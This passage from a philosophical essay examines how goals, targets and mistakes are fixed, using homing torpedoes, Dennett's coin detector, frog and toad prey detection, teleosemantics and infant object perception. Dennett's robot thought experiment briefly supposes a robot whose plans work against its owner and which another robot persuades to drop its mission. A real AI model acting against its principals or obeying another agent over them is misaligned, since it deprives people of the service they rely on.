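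Even "the loudest sound" can mean either the sound from the most powerful source or the sound that is strongest at the torpedo. Suppose the pipes give out ten times as much sound as the propellers and trail 200 metres behind them. The strength of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so the propellers are louder at the torpedo only if the pipes are more than √10, or about 3.2, times as far away. If the torpedo is 50 metres to one side of the propellers, the pipes are 206 metres away, or about four times as far, and the propellers sound about 1.7 times as loud. The torpedo's course depends on the strength of each sound when it reaches the hydrophones.

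The torpedo may steer toward empty water. If two equally noisy ships sail side by side and the torpedo approaches midway between them, both hydrophones pick up the same amount of sound, so the rudder stays in the middle and the torpedo heads for the gap. The loop maintains only a balance between two electrical signals, which can come from a noisy ship straight ahead or from a pair of ships with empty water between them.

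The noise-making pipes are a problem for the 1943 account. If the goal is whatever sends the signals that correct the course, the pipes were the goal and the torpedo reached it. If the ship was the goal all along, the signals that steered the torpedo did not come from its goal, and something other than feedback must explain why the ship was the goal. The German navy was sure that hitting the pipes was a failure, but it was judging by its own aim of sinking the ship.

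The torpedo could still count as having hit its target if the target was the whole train of escort ship, cable and pipes, since the pipes are part of that train. The cable makes the ship and pipes move together, much as straps do with a truck and its load. The feedback loop can't rule out this larger target, because the sound is the same whether the pipes are a separate object or the tail end of one 300 metres long.

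### A search that finds nothing

A torpedo may run through an empty sea until its battery is flat. In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler used this kind of case to argue against the feedback account. If having a goal means standing in some relation to an object, or receiving signals from it, then a search for something that doesn't exist has no goal, yet people often look for things that aren't there.

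Nahas quotes a 1918 example from the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, in which someone hunts for a pin. The person isn't looking for any particular pin, and there may be no pin in the room. Perry compared the search to a real lock, and finding a pin to an imagined key that would fit the lock if the key existed. Similarly, one might say that a torpedo in an empty sea has a ship as its target because it *would* turn towards a ship if one came within range.

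This gives the search a goal but brings back the earlier difficulty. Just as several keys can fit one lock, the torpedo would also turn towards a set of pipes or the submarine that fired it. A person hunting for a pin wants to fasten something with it, so it seems easy to say why a shiny splinter wouldn't do. To say why the pipes or the submarine wouldn't do for the torpedo, we would have to mention what somebody else wants.

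Perry's answer also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to identify goals from behaviour alone, because an observer can't see an object that isn't there. As Nahas points out, the observer has to infer the goal from some "propensity" inside the searcher, which Perry never made quite clear. An engineer can open a torpedo's casing and learn from the circuit which sounds would move the rudder, including sounds the torpedo has never picked up. But the 1943 account was supposed to identify goals without looking inside, and even the circuit diagram doesn't distinguish a ship from anything else that makes the same sound.

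### What the engineers supplied

Feedback lets the torpedo reach the noise from many starting points and after many disturbances. The heat ray lacked this. Its fire stops at the iron frame, but nothing steers the flames towards the frame again if something pushes them back. The torpedo's circuits and the water keep it heading for equal signals, and would do so even if everybody forgot what torpedoes were for. It could even head for the crew that fired it, against everyone's intent.

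The engineers chose everything that makes this tendency useful. They tuned the hydrophones to pitches at which propellers are loud and set how strong a sound had to be before the rudder responded. They could have added a magnetic detector, which would respond to a steel hull and probably not to a few pipes, but it would also respond to a steel barge of the same size. It also would not have settled whether the target was the ship or its hull, since the two are always in the same place.

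They also decided which way the rudder should turn. Suppose a mechanic swaps the wires from the two hydrophones. The torpedo now turns until it points away from any noise, and if a current pushes it round, it corrects itself. Its feedback works as well as before. Someone who watched it from outside, as Rosenblueth and colleagues recommended, would conclude that it was seeking quiet water, while the mechanic would say it was wired wrongly. Nothing in the feedback loop shows which description is right, because both fit everything the torpedo does.

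The philosopher Hans Jonas complained that the feedback account confuses *serving* a purpose with *carrying out* a purpose. This seems right about the ship, which was the German navy's target and became the torpedo's only because the navy had built the torpedo to hit ships. The complaint is less convincing about the noise. The navy didn't want to hit pipes, so the torpedo wasn't serving anyone's purpose when it chased them, though its tendency to do so came from the design.

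None of this settles where the ship or the torpedo ends. The 1943 paper begins with "any object", already set apart from its surroundings for study, and discusses its goals only after that. Yet the torpedo's feedback loop runs from the rudder through the sea and back to the hydrophones. Nahas quotes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described his own feedback machine as "the whole thing, organism and environment". A realist can reply that the torpedo's casing holds together and the water around it doesn't, which is a physical reason to draw the boundary at the casing. But that reason would apply equally to a torpedo without feedback.

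## A coin detector in Panama and a frog that snaps at pellets: what makes a response a mistake

When the homing torpedo chased a set of towed pipes, it made a mistake only by the standard of the navy that built it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the same problem with a simpler device, the coin checker in a drinks machine. He called it a "two-bitser", because "two bits" is American slang for a quarter, the 25-cent coin.

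When a disc with about the weight, width, thickness and metal of a US quarter drops through the slot, the two-bitser goes into an internal state that Dennett called Q, and the customer gets a drink. Some slugs, which are worthless metal discs, also put it into state Q. Most people would call that a mistake, although a slug acts on the machinery by the same physical laws as a quarter, and an engineer who knew the machine well could predict which slugs it would accept.

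Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Dennett learned from a coin dealer that American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. Their designs differ, but a standard drinks machine responds to both coins in the same way. In the US, a quarter-balboa is a slug. If a Panamanian company installs the machine to collect quarter-balboas, they become the coins it should accept, and the US quarter becomes the slug.

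Suppose the machine accepted 990 US quarters, six quarter-balboas and four worthless discs. If it was in Ohio and the owner wanted only US quarters, it made ten mistakes. If it was in Panama and the owner wanted only quarter-balboas, it made 994. US coins also circulate in Panama, so a real owner there would probably want both, which leaves four mistakes. The machine did the same thing in each case, but the number of mistakes depends on what somebody wanted from it.

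The owner's intent determines which coins the machine is for, but a quarter and a quarter-balboa are different coins only because the United States and Panama have different monetary conventions.

The machine gets its target when somebody selects it for a job, so moving it is not enough to change the target. Dennett says that if the holder of the Pepsi franchise in Panama chose the machine because it detects quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection, even if its counter still shows ten years of American coins. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although somebody may soon notice that it is useful and put it to work.

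Dennett doesn't think the selector has the final say, though. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. We can describe what the maker planned and what the object does well, but Dennett thinks nothing has to settle what it is really for.

The two-bitser is deliberately almost too simple to be interesting. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) explained that he wanted a case in which nobody would look for a deep fact about which responses were errors. Anyone who believes there are deeper facts in more complicated cases then has to say which feature introduces them. He also allowed that we could stop talking about mistakes and describe only the mechanism, but then it would be hard to explain why engineers redesign machines that accept too many slugs.

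### A shopping list in the head

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its aboutness is *derived*. A state has *original* aboutness if it is about something without depending on such use. Philosophers usually call aboutness "intentionality", which has no special connection with intent.

Many philosophers think that the two-bitser's state Q has derived aboutness at most, whereas a person's thought about milk has original aboutness. When Dennett raised the coin detector with the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, Fodor immediately called it irrelevant for this reason. Dennett illustrates the disagreement with an imaginary man, Jones, who travels to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses, and looks at one. Fodor's side holds that there is a fact, however hard to discover, about whether Jones mistakenly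 believes he is seeing a horse or correctly believes he is seeing a schmorse. Dennett thinks that Jones is in the same position as the machine in Panama.

He defends this with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and keep out of danger. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to bargain with other robots. Some of its plans could go against your interests, and another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

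If artefacts have only derived aboutness, the robot's plans are about power stations only because of what you wanted. But Dennett, borrowing an idea from the biologist Richard Dawkins, argues that people are in the same situation. Natural selection shaped our bodies and brains into machines that preserve genes, and we too can adopt goals that don't help our genes. If the robot's aboutness is derived, ours is derived too, from natural selection. Selection has no thoughts or plans, and it "chooses" only in the sense that some variants leave more copies than others.

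Dennett concludes that thinkers have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, and that where two readings fit the evidence equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. He expects people to dislike both conclusions. He imagines a tribe who call the gas in their marshes "glug", and who have only come across methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it "glug" too. Until somebody teaches them chemistry, he says, nothing makes this a mistake or a correct use of the word.

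Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa defend original aboutness in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006). They find four claims in Dennett's argument: that humans lack original aboutness, that they have only derived aboutness, that there is no distinction between the two, and that nothing has original aboutness. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. On their view, words and street signs get their content from thoughts. They add that if thoughts instead got their content from language, language would have underived content, which Dennett denies.

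They also point out that even if people are born with some representations, those are not representations *for* genes, because genes don't use them. A shopping list, by contrast, is about milk because a shopper reads it that way. Natural selection could explain why people are able to think about milk without being the source of those thoughts' content.

Adams and Aizawa still need to explain what gives a thought its content. In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) calls the lack of such a theory a "glaring hole" in their position. He adds that they accept that derived and original contents differ only in how they arise, and concludes that the distinction isn't important for understanding cognition. But the distinction does matter for the coin detector, because whoever gives the machine its target can also change that target.

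### The uncle and the eagle's wing

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, criticizes Dennett's comparison between natural selection and a designer. A programmer's work is enough to explain what a program is supposed to do, but Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that natural selection is enough to explain what a mind is supposed to do.

Nanay takes one argument from the American philosopher Elliott Sober. An animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful new trait. The other dies young. The survivor has a daughter, who inherits the trait and would have inherited it whether or not her uncle had died. So the selection that removed the uncle doesn't explain why she has the trait. Nanay says this argument is controversial, and he has argued elsewhere that selection over many generations can help to explain such traits. He also accepts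 that Dennett could still use selection to explain why a trait is common in a population.

Nanay's other reason concerns how we sort traits into kinds. Selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not on yours, so to conclude that your heart is for pumping blood, we need a reason to count it as the same kind of thing as theirs. We can't say that they share a function, because the function is what we are trying to explain. We can't rely on shape either, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent alone isn't enough, because an eagle's wings descend from the forelegs of an ancient amphibian, just as its eyes descend from that animal's eyes, yet we count only the eyes as the same kind of thing. According to Nanay, the only difference is that the limbs came to be selected for something new, so sorting by descent also relies on function.

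Someone might avoid the circle by explaining the wing's function without appealing to kinds. They could say that the eagle's wing is for flying because the limbs it recently descended from were copied because they kept birds in the air, whether or not we call them all wings. If that works, it supports the view that selection can give a part of an animal a target. It helps Dennett less, because Nanay could still say that such a target isn't derived the way a program's is.

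### A fly-sized dot on a picture of grass

Nobody built the frog or wants it to catch flies, yet it seems to make mistakes. If someone tosses a small lead pellet past it, it may snap up and swallow the pellet.

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded signals from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. They placed an aluminium hemisphere 36 centimetres wide in front of one of the frog's eyes. Magnets held small objects to the inside of the hemisphere, and they moved the objects with a larger magnet on the outside. An object three millimetres wide took up about one degree of the frog's view.

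Some fibres responded to sharp edges, others to moving edges, and others to a drop in light. The most striking group, the *convexity detectors*, responded to small dark objects with curved edges. These fibres typically responded to an object up to three degrees wide as it passed, and kept responding if it stopped in view. Turning off the light for a tenth of a second ended the response, which did not resume when the light came back on. When the experimenters moved a large dark square into view, the fibres did not respond if a straight edge came first but responded well if a corner did.

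They then showed the frog a colour photograph of flowers and grass from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph about produced no response. When they moved a fly-sized dot across it, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the dot to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared.

The frog's eye contains part of a selection rule. It responds more strongly to a dark patch that moves separately from its surroundings, and more strongly to a single larger spot than to two or three spots moving together. This tendency is built in rather than set by convention. It also follows a physical difference, since a fly holds together and can leave the grass. But the tendency can fail to match the physical division. A fly clinging to a swaying leaf would probably get no special response, even though it is still separate from the leaf.

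Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The frog's behaviour both supports that name and casts doubt on it. A frog leaps at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect, including a dangled scrap of meat, but will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. The fibres also respond to how much of the view an object takes up, so a five-millimetre fly at 30 centimetres and a five-centimetre bird at three metres both register as about one degree wide. Later, the physiologist Otto-Joachim Grüsser showed that no type of cell in the retina detects prey specifically.

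### Worms, antiworms and a white stripe

The German biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied the same question in toads, starting with their behaviour. He moved cardboard shapes around a toad and counted how often it turned towards them. *Correlation Analysis of Prey Feature Detectors in Toads* (Ewert, 1978) describes one set of experiments in which he began with a small square and made it 2, 4, 8 and 10 times as long in one direction. He called the shape "worm-like" if its long side lay along the direction of movement, and "antiworm-like" if it lay across it.

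Toads turned eagerly towards the worm shape and ignored the antiworm. They approached small squares and moved away from large ones, according to the summary in OpenWetWare's *Bio154JM08/Toolbox/Lecture 9*. The same horizontal cardboard strip is a worm if it moves sideways and an antiworm if it moves up or down.

Recordings from freely moving toads linked this behaviour to cells deeper in the brain than the retina. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, describes cells that fired strongly at a worm shape just before the toad turned or snapped, but only once or twice at an antiworm. Unlike retinal cells, they responded to an object's actual size, not just to how much of the view it filled. When the researchers destroyed a nearby region that normally inhibits these cells, the toad could no longer tell worms from antiworms.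 Ewert prefers the name "prey detectors" to "worm detectors" because the cells also respond to beetles and millipedes.

The toad snaps at the front end of a black stripe moving across a white background, which is a good way to catch a worm. When the colours are reversed, it snaps at the back end and usually hits the empty space behind the stripe. Ewert explains that in both cases the toad aims at the place where the light drops. A black stripe darkens the background at its front end, while a white stripe uncovers dark background at its back end.

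If the target is the place where the light drops, both snaps are equally good, but if it is something to eat, only the snap at the black stripe is useful. The second answer seems better, though we can't tell why from the recordings alone, since the same mechanism produces both snaps.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

In the 1980s several philosophers proposed that natural selection could supply the missing standard. Their view, called *teleosemantics*, is that what a state is about depends on the function of the state or of the mechanism that uses or produces it.

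The proposal solved a problem with an earlier theory by the American philosopher Fred Dretske. In 1981 he held, roughly, that a signal carries the information that a fly is there only if some law connects the signal with flies. As *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, this makes it hard to see how the signal could ever be wrong. If pellets also produce the signal, it carries only the information that a fly or a pellet is there. Appealing to functions avoids this problem, because something can have a function and fail to perform it, as a heart does when it stops pumping blood.

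But the frog's signal could have several functions, which give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| Near the frog | What the frog does | If the target is a fly | If the target is food | If the target is a small dark moving thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passing fly | snaps | correct | correct | correct |
| A passing beetle | snaps | mistake | correct | correct |
| A passing pellet | snaps | mistake | mistake | correct |
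| A motionless fly | ignores it | mistake | mistake | correct |

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that the frog's signal is about food. She looks at whatever *uses* the signal, which in the frog is the system that throws out the tongue and swallows. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive when it brought them food, and the food's dark colour made no difference to digestion. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies her method to vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. On this account, the calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those are the situations in which each response would help the monkeys survive.

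Millikan's account explains why the pellet is a mistake, but it can imply that animals represent things they cannot detect. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which come to like the colour red and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorfs, which prowl below, so the liking for red spreads. On Millikan's account, the state that sends kimus uphill seems to be about the absence of snorfs, though no kimu could recognise a snorf.

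Karen Neander thinks the frog's signal is about something small, dark and moving. She bases this on what the visual system has the function of responding *to*, following biologists such as Ewert, who explain prey-catching in terms of size, shape and movement. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly and is unlucky that it isn't food. Mistakes are still possible. A toad whose brain injury makes it treat a large moving object as prey is no longer responding to what its visual system evolved to pick out. The drawback of her view is that it leaves food out of what the signal is about, even though getting food is the most obvious reason the system evolved.

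Dretske later decided that a history of selection was not enough and that the animal had to learn. If rewards teach an animal to respond to some of the things it meets, an internal state can acquire a definite function during the animal's life. He accepted that innate states therefore don't count as concepts or beliefs, so a frog's inborn response wouldn't give it a belief about flies. Toads may be a better case for him. According to *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (2010), their mechanism for recognising prey is innate but experience can partly change it, and toads that have repeatedly taken mealworms from an experimenter's hand come to treat the hand as prey.

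Fodor objected that nothing marks the point where learning ends and mistakes start to count. If a toad snaps at an empty hand, it could be making a mistake or still learning what to snap at. Dennett added that if learning can give a state a function within one lifetime, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations.

### Properties that always came together

*Teleosemantics* lists Fodor among the first to develop the idea, but he became its best-known critic. He argued that natural selection can't favor one property over another if the two always occurred together. Suppose every small dark moving thing within a frog's reach was a fly in the ponds where frogs evolved. A frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small dark moving things would then have caught the same insects and left the same number of offspring. Their history doesn't seem to settle whether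 the target is flies or small dark moving things.

Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* gives part of an answer. He describes a toy that contains layers with holes in them and balls of different sizes. Each size has its own colour, and the smallest balls are green. When a child shakes the toy, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, because the same balls would have fallen through if they had been red. Two properties can always occur together even though only one of them causes the selection.

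This rules out many candidates, such as "a fly or a lead pellet", because no pellet ever helped a frog to survive. But it doesn't settle whether the target is food or small dark things. Frogs snapped at flies because the flies were dark and moving, and benefited because the flies were nourishing. Neander gives the parallel case of a mutation that alters an antelope's haemoglobin, so that its blood takes up more oxygen and it can live at higher altitudes. Selection favoured the mutation for all of these effects, since each leads to the next. In the same way, the frog catches food by responding to small dark moving things, so a theory needs some further reason to call one of them the target.

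Other candidate targets always occur together. A frog that swallows a fly also swallows the fly's attached parts and a brief stage of the fly's life. No change to the pond could make one of these nourishing without the others. Quine's difficulty about rabbits therefore arises even for an animal without words. Selection can explain why the frog treats a fly differently from grass, but it doesn't seem able to settle whether the frog's target is a whole fly or a fly's parts joined together.

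Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that what natural selection has selected for is often vague, but argues that the vagueness is local and that most of nature's purposes are definite within fairly narrow limits. That seems right about the toad with the brain injury. Snapping at something far too big to swallow is a mistake on both her view and Neander's, and it doesn't take anyone's intention or agreement to make it one. The pellet is different, because the frog's history supports two standards, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake by only one of them. The owner of the drinks machine in Panama could settle a similar doubt by saying which coins it should accept, but nobody can settle the frog's case that way.

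### A frog made by lightning

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into a replica of him. Suppose the lightning makes a frog instead. It matches an ordinary frog molecule for molecule, so it snaps at flies and pellets in the same way. But it has no ancestors, so natural selection did not shape its eyes or tongue. On a theory in which targets come only from a history of selection, the frog's snaps are neither correct nor mistaken.

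Critics think this shows that such theories are wrong. The replica gets hungry when it misses a fly, and a biologist who examined it would find nothing missing. The conclusion is even harder to accept about a person, since your replica would apparently have no beliefs, although it would argue that it did.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. Her theory is meant to explain what beliefs and perceptions actually are, as chemists explain what water is, and a liquid that only looked like water would not be water. A critic can reply that the comparison counts against her, because such a liquid differs from water in composition, while the replica has the same composition as a frog and differs only in its past.

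The case also separates being an object from having a target. A realist can say that the replica is an organism with the same boundaries as any other frog, because its parts hold together and take part in a life. Its physical and chemical properties are enough to distinguish it from the swamp, but on these theories its snaps are not about anything. A torpedo made by lightning would also have no target on these theories, but it would have one on the 1943 account, because its feedback would work.

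Evolution produces a less fanciful version whenever a useful trait first appears. Sober supposes that a mutation gave one stegosaurus the first fins on its back, and asks whether those fins were an adaptation for cooling. He leans towards saying that they were not, but that the same fins in later animals were. By the same reasoning, the first frog with a working fly detector would have eaten well even though its detector did not have the function of finding flies. Its descendants' detectors would have acquired that function gradually, with no clear first generation.

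A two-bitser made by lightning could get a target sooner, once a drinks company found it in the swamp and decided which coins it was meant to accept.

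## Infants, pointing and names: whether objects are seen before conventions are learned

A frog's way of grouping its surroundings can't come from convention, because frogs don't learn any. People do, so a conventionalist could say that we divide the world into pumpkins and twigs because our elders taught us to. In the forum discussion that noAxioms started, Count Timothy von Icarus raised a difficulty for this view. When a toddler points towards a pumpkin and asks what it is, adults know that she means the pumpkin, and not half of it plus some of the background. If she didn't already experience the pumpkin as one thing, her questions would be about random patches of the scene, and learning to talk would be hopelessly complicated. noAxioms answered that the convention is implied when the child points.

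A toddler who asks questions has had a year or two to pick up conventions. Four-month-old infants are a better test because they can't point yet and they understand almost no words.

### A rod behind a block

In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed 16 infants of about four months a 53-centimetre black rod that slid from side to side behind a wooden block. The block always hid the middle of the rod. Adults see one rod in this display, but an infant might see two short sticks.

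Infants look less and less at a display they keep seeing, and look longer again when something strikes them as new. The experiment relied on this:

1. The infant watched the rod and block repeatedly, until looking time had fallen by half.
2. The experimenters removed the block.
3. They showed the infant a complete rod and, in alternation, two pieces of rod with a 10-centimetre gap where the block had been.
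4. They measured how much longer the infant looked at each than at the last showing of the rod and block.

An infant who had seen one rod should find the gap new, while an infant who had seen two sticks should find the complete rod new. The table gives the average increase in looking for this group and for groups that started with other displays.

| What the infants saw first | Increase for the connected figure | Increase for the broken figure |
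|---|---|---|
| Rod moving as a unit behind the block | 0.6 seconds | 32.2 seconds |
| Top of the rod moving, bottom still | 8.2 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Rod standing still behind the block | 3.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Rod above and an irregular shape below, moving together | 5.4 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

The infants in the top row treated the complete rod as familiar, although the broken one was closer to what they had seen. The infants in the second row had no preference, so those in the top row weren't simply attracted to gaps. The effect was strong the first time each figure appeared, but there was no reliable difference on the second showing.

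Infants who saw a motionless rod seem to have had no definite impression of its hidden part. Infants could tell the two test figures apart, since those who first saw a complete rod in front of the block later looked 8.9 seconds longer at the broken one. Ten college students, however, rated even the motionless rod as connected. Of all the figures they saw as one object, they were least sure about the mismatched pair that moved together. The students took account of shape and colour, while the infants seemed to rely on movement alone.

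Nobody had taught these infants a convention about rods, so the result counts against the claim that people need one to find objects. It is weaker evidence about whether the infants' way of finding objects matches the world. For half of the infants who saw the rod move, the "rod" was two separate pieces moving in step behind the block. Things that move together are usually joined, but these weren't. A realist can say that the infants were wrong about the joint and that the wood, not their way of seeing, made them wrong. A conventionalist can accept this and still ask why a joint should make two pieces of wood into one object.

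### Three days old

Kellman and Spelke suggested that people may begin life with a notion of things that hold together and move as units. In 1990, Alan Slater and his colleagues repeated the experiment with newborns and got the opposite result. The newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces.

The rod in that study was only about four millimetres behind the block, and newborns have poor eyesight, so they may not have seen that it was behind anything. Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1994), in *The Role of Three-dimensional Depth Cues in Infants' Perception*, widened the gap to 15 centimetres and tested 16 babies who were three days old on average. These babies also looked longer at the complete rod. The researchers, who included Kellman and Spelke, thought it would be premature to conclude that newborns see only what is in view. Newborns may be unable to detect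 that the two ends of the rod are moving together.

Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, tested this explanation with stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears at one position after another instead of moving continuously. With this motion, babies about 72 hours old did perceive a connected object. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, concluded that the ability works from birth "given the right conditions". Other researchers still hold that newborns see only visible surfaces. Johnson, Davidow and colleagues (2008), in *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition*, investigated whether the later ability comes from how infants move their eyes and how well they detect motion. In a more recent summary, in *Infant Perception*, Johnson reports that infants succeed at two months with moving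 objects whose edges line up, and at six or seven months with motionless ones. The condition that edges line up suggests that shape may matter more than the 1983 experiments implied.

This disagreement is important for psychology but makes little difference to conventionalism. Even if babies had to watch things for two months to learn that parts which move together are usually joined, they would be learning it from the things themselves. No group agreed on it, and a group that taught babies the reverse would leave them unable to find their way around.

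### A duck and a ball

Seeing a rod as one thing differs from seeing it as a rod. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) use the philosophers' term *sortal* for a concept that determines what counts as one thing and what counts as the same thing again. Nobody can count what is in a pack of cards without a sortal, because the pack can be counted as 52 cards, four suits or billions of molecules. Xu and Carey proposed that infants start with a single sortal, roughly "bounded thing that moves on a continuous path", and acquire others such as "duck" and "ball" later.

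The psychologist T. G. R. Bower had earlier reported evidence to the contrary. In his account, five-month-olds were disturbed when a toy rabbit went behind a screen and a ball came out. Other researchers failed to replicate this, and in some of their studies even 18-month-olds followed the new object with their eyes as if nothing had happened. But an infant could follow the ball and still remember the rabbit.

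Xu and Carey therefore removed the screen and measured how long infants looked. In one experiment, ten-month-olds saw an object come out from the left of one screen and an identical object come out from the right of another, with nothing crossing the space between them. When the screens were removed, the infants looked for 9.3 seconds at a single object and 7.5 seconds at two. They apparently expected two, since one object couldn't have crossed the space unseen.

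Another experiment used only one screen. A toy duck came out on one side and went back, and then a ball came out on the other side and went back. Adults conclude that there are two toys. Ten-month-olds looked at two toys for 3.0 seconds longer than at one, but infants who had seen nothing come out looked at two for 3.4 seconds longer, so seeing the duck and the ball had made almost no difference. If the experimenters first showed both toys at once, the infants did expect two. By 12 months, infants expected two even without first seeing both at once.

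The same pattern appears when the objects are in full view. Xu reports in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* that ten-month-olds who saw a cup standing on a shoe didn't treat them as two things until the cup moved separately from the shoe. Twelve-month-olds treated them as two things without the movement.

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suggested instead that the ten-month-olds failed because remembering one event and comparing it with another was too hard. In simpler tasks, where the mismatch came within a single event, infants younger than ten months did use an object's appearance. But Lin et al. (2024) report that even 12-month-olds fail when the two objects belong to the same kind and differ only in features such as size or colour. The age at which infants succeed therefore depends on the task, but they seem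 to use place and movement more readily than kind.

The two ways of counting can conflict. Xu and Carey give the example of a junk car in a crusher. The metal follows a continuous path, so something bounded survives, but at some point the car is no longer a car. An infant with only the general sortal would have no reason to notice that anything had ended.

### What a word adds

Infants begin to succeed with the duck and the ball at about the age when they begin to understand nouns. Xu (2002), in *The role of language in acquiring object kind concepts in infancy*, tested whether words could help younger infants. Nine-month-olds expected two objects if they heard a different word as each toy appeared, but not if they heard the same word both times. Two different tones, two other sounds or two emotional expressions didn't help. Xu suggested that a word works as an "essence placeholder": the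 infant can infer from it that a kind is present before knowing what distinguishes that kind.

Words also change what slightly older infants expect of objects. In *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds' Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task*, Graham, Keates and colleagues (2013) showed 36 infants an object with a hidden property. The infants expected other objects to have the property too when the experimenters used the same noun for them, even if they looked different, but expected it less when the nouns differed. Switzer and Graham (2017) found something similar with 70 infants in *14- to 16-Month-Olds Attend to Distinct Labels in an Inductive Reasoning Task*, though only for objects that looked alike.

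The sounds of words are conventional, and the choice of which things share a noun is partly conventional too. Convention therefore affects how infants sort things from quite an early age. But the nine-month-olds who heard two words used them as evidence about what was behind the screen, and the number of toys there did not depend on how many words the experimenter said.

### "Gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so anyone who points to one of these also points to the others.

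The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" would suggest that the word means the whole animal, but only if the linguist has correctly identified the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "belongs with" instead, the linguist has asked whether one rabbit part belongs with another, and the answer is still "yes". Each reading of "gavagai" remains possible as long as the linguist adjusts the readings of other words to suit it.

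A child learning a first language faces the same problem without another language to translate into. The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children start by assuming that a new word names a whole object. In *Is the Object Concept Formal?*, a review of work on the concept of an object, Casati (2004) reports Paul Bloom's argument that this assumption comes from perception. Children favour whole objects when they follow things with their eyes, learn words and count, and one tendency in perception could explain all three. When young children are asked to count forks and one is broken in two, they often count each piece as a fork.

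The whole-object assumption can only be a starting point, because children learn words like "hand" and "flock". Bloom suggests that they will also accept a part or a group if its behavior doesn't look like coincidence, as when birds fly in the same direction. Even so, the assumption works much better for a pumpkin than for a twig. If a child points at a twig on an oak, the whole object is the tree, so an adult who answers "a twig" must be relying on something else.

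Markman's proposal explains why children and adults usually understand each other. They share a tendency that leads them to the same reading. But Quine claimed that behaviour fits several readings, and this also applies to how infants look at a broken rod. An infant who expected a rod and an infant who expected rod parts attached to one another would both stare at the gap. Choosing between these descriptions would require something more, such as Lewis's idea that a whole rabbit is a more eligible thing to mean.

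Raftopoulos and Müller (2006), in *Nonconceptual Demonstrative Reference*, think that perception can settle what "this" refers to. On their account, early vision separates a scene into discrete things and opens an "object-file", a sort of temporary record, for each. Early vision follows each thing mainly by its place and movement, before the person has recognized it. This explains how somebody can say "It's a bird, it's a plane, no, it's Superman" and be talking about one thing throughout. Casati replied to a similar proposal with the sentence "It's a cat, it's a shadow, it's a hole… no, it's a picture." We can understand this too, although shadows and holes are not material things. People can apparently follow something and call it "this" before it is clear that there is an object there.

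### Following the finger

In the forum discussion, noAxioms mentioned having an autistic son who, when somebody points at something, looks at the fingertip and wonders what is there. Wittgenstein imagined a person who naturally looked from the fingertip back towards the wrist, and nothing about an outstretched finger rules this out.

Most infants go through a period of looking at the hand when someone points. They usually begin to follow a point to something nearby at around nine to twelve months, well after the age of the infants who watched the rod. Pointing also varies between communities. Yupno speakers in Papua New Guinea often point by wrinkling the nose and turning the head towards the thing they mean, and a visitor has to learn that this is pointing.

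noAxioms is therefore right that a pointing gesture relies on something shared and at least partly learned. But what the child learns is which way to look. How much of the scene to take in when she gets there is a separate matter, and at that point she can use an ability she had months earlier.

### Wax kidneys and piles of sand

English grammar distinguishes things people count from stuff they don't, as in "a dog" and "some sand". Quine thought that children learn to tell objects from stuff by mastering this grammar. Japanese has no such distinction. Its speakers count both dogs and paper with extra words, a little like "two sheets of paper" in English. If Quine was right, Japanese children should have trouble telling objects from stuff where English-speaking children do not.

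The psychologists Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner tested this in 1997 with two-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults. They gave something a made-up name and asked which of two other things had the same name, one with the same shape but a different material, or one with the same material but a different shape. The answers depended on what they had named:

- With complex objects, such as a lemon squeezer, speakers of both languages chose the same shape, even at the age of two.
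- With simple solid shapes, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax, English speakers still chose the shape. Japanese children were divided, and Japanese adults leaned towards the material.
- With substances such as sand in a neat pile, Japanese speakers tended to choose the material, while English speakers were less consistent.

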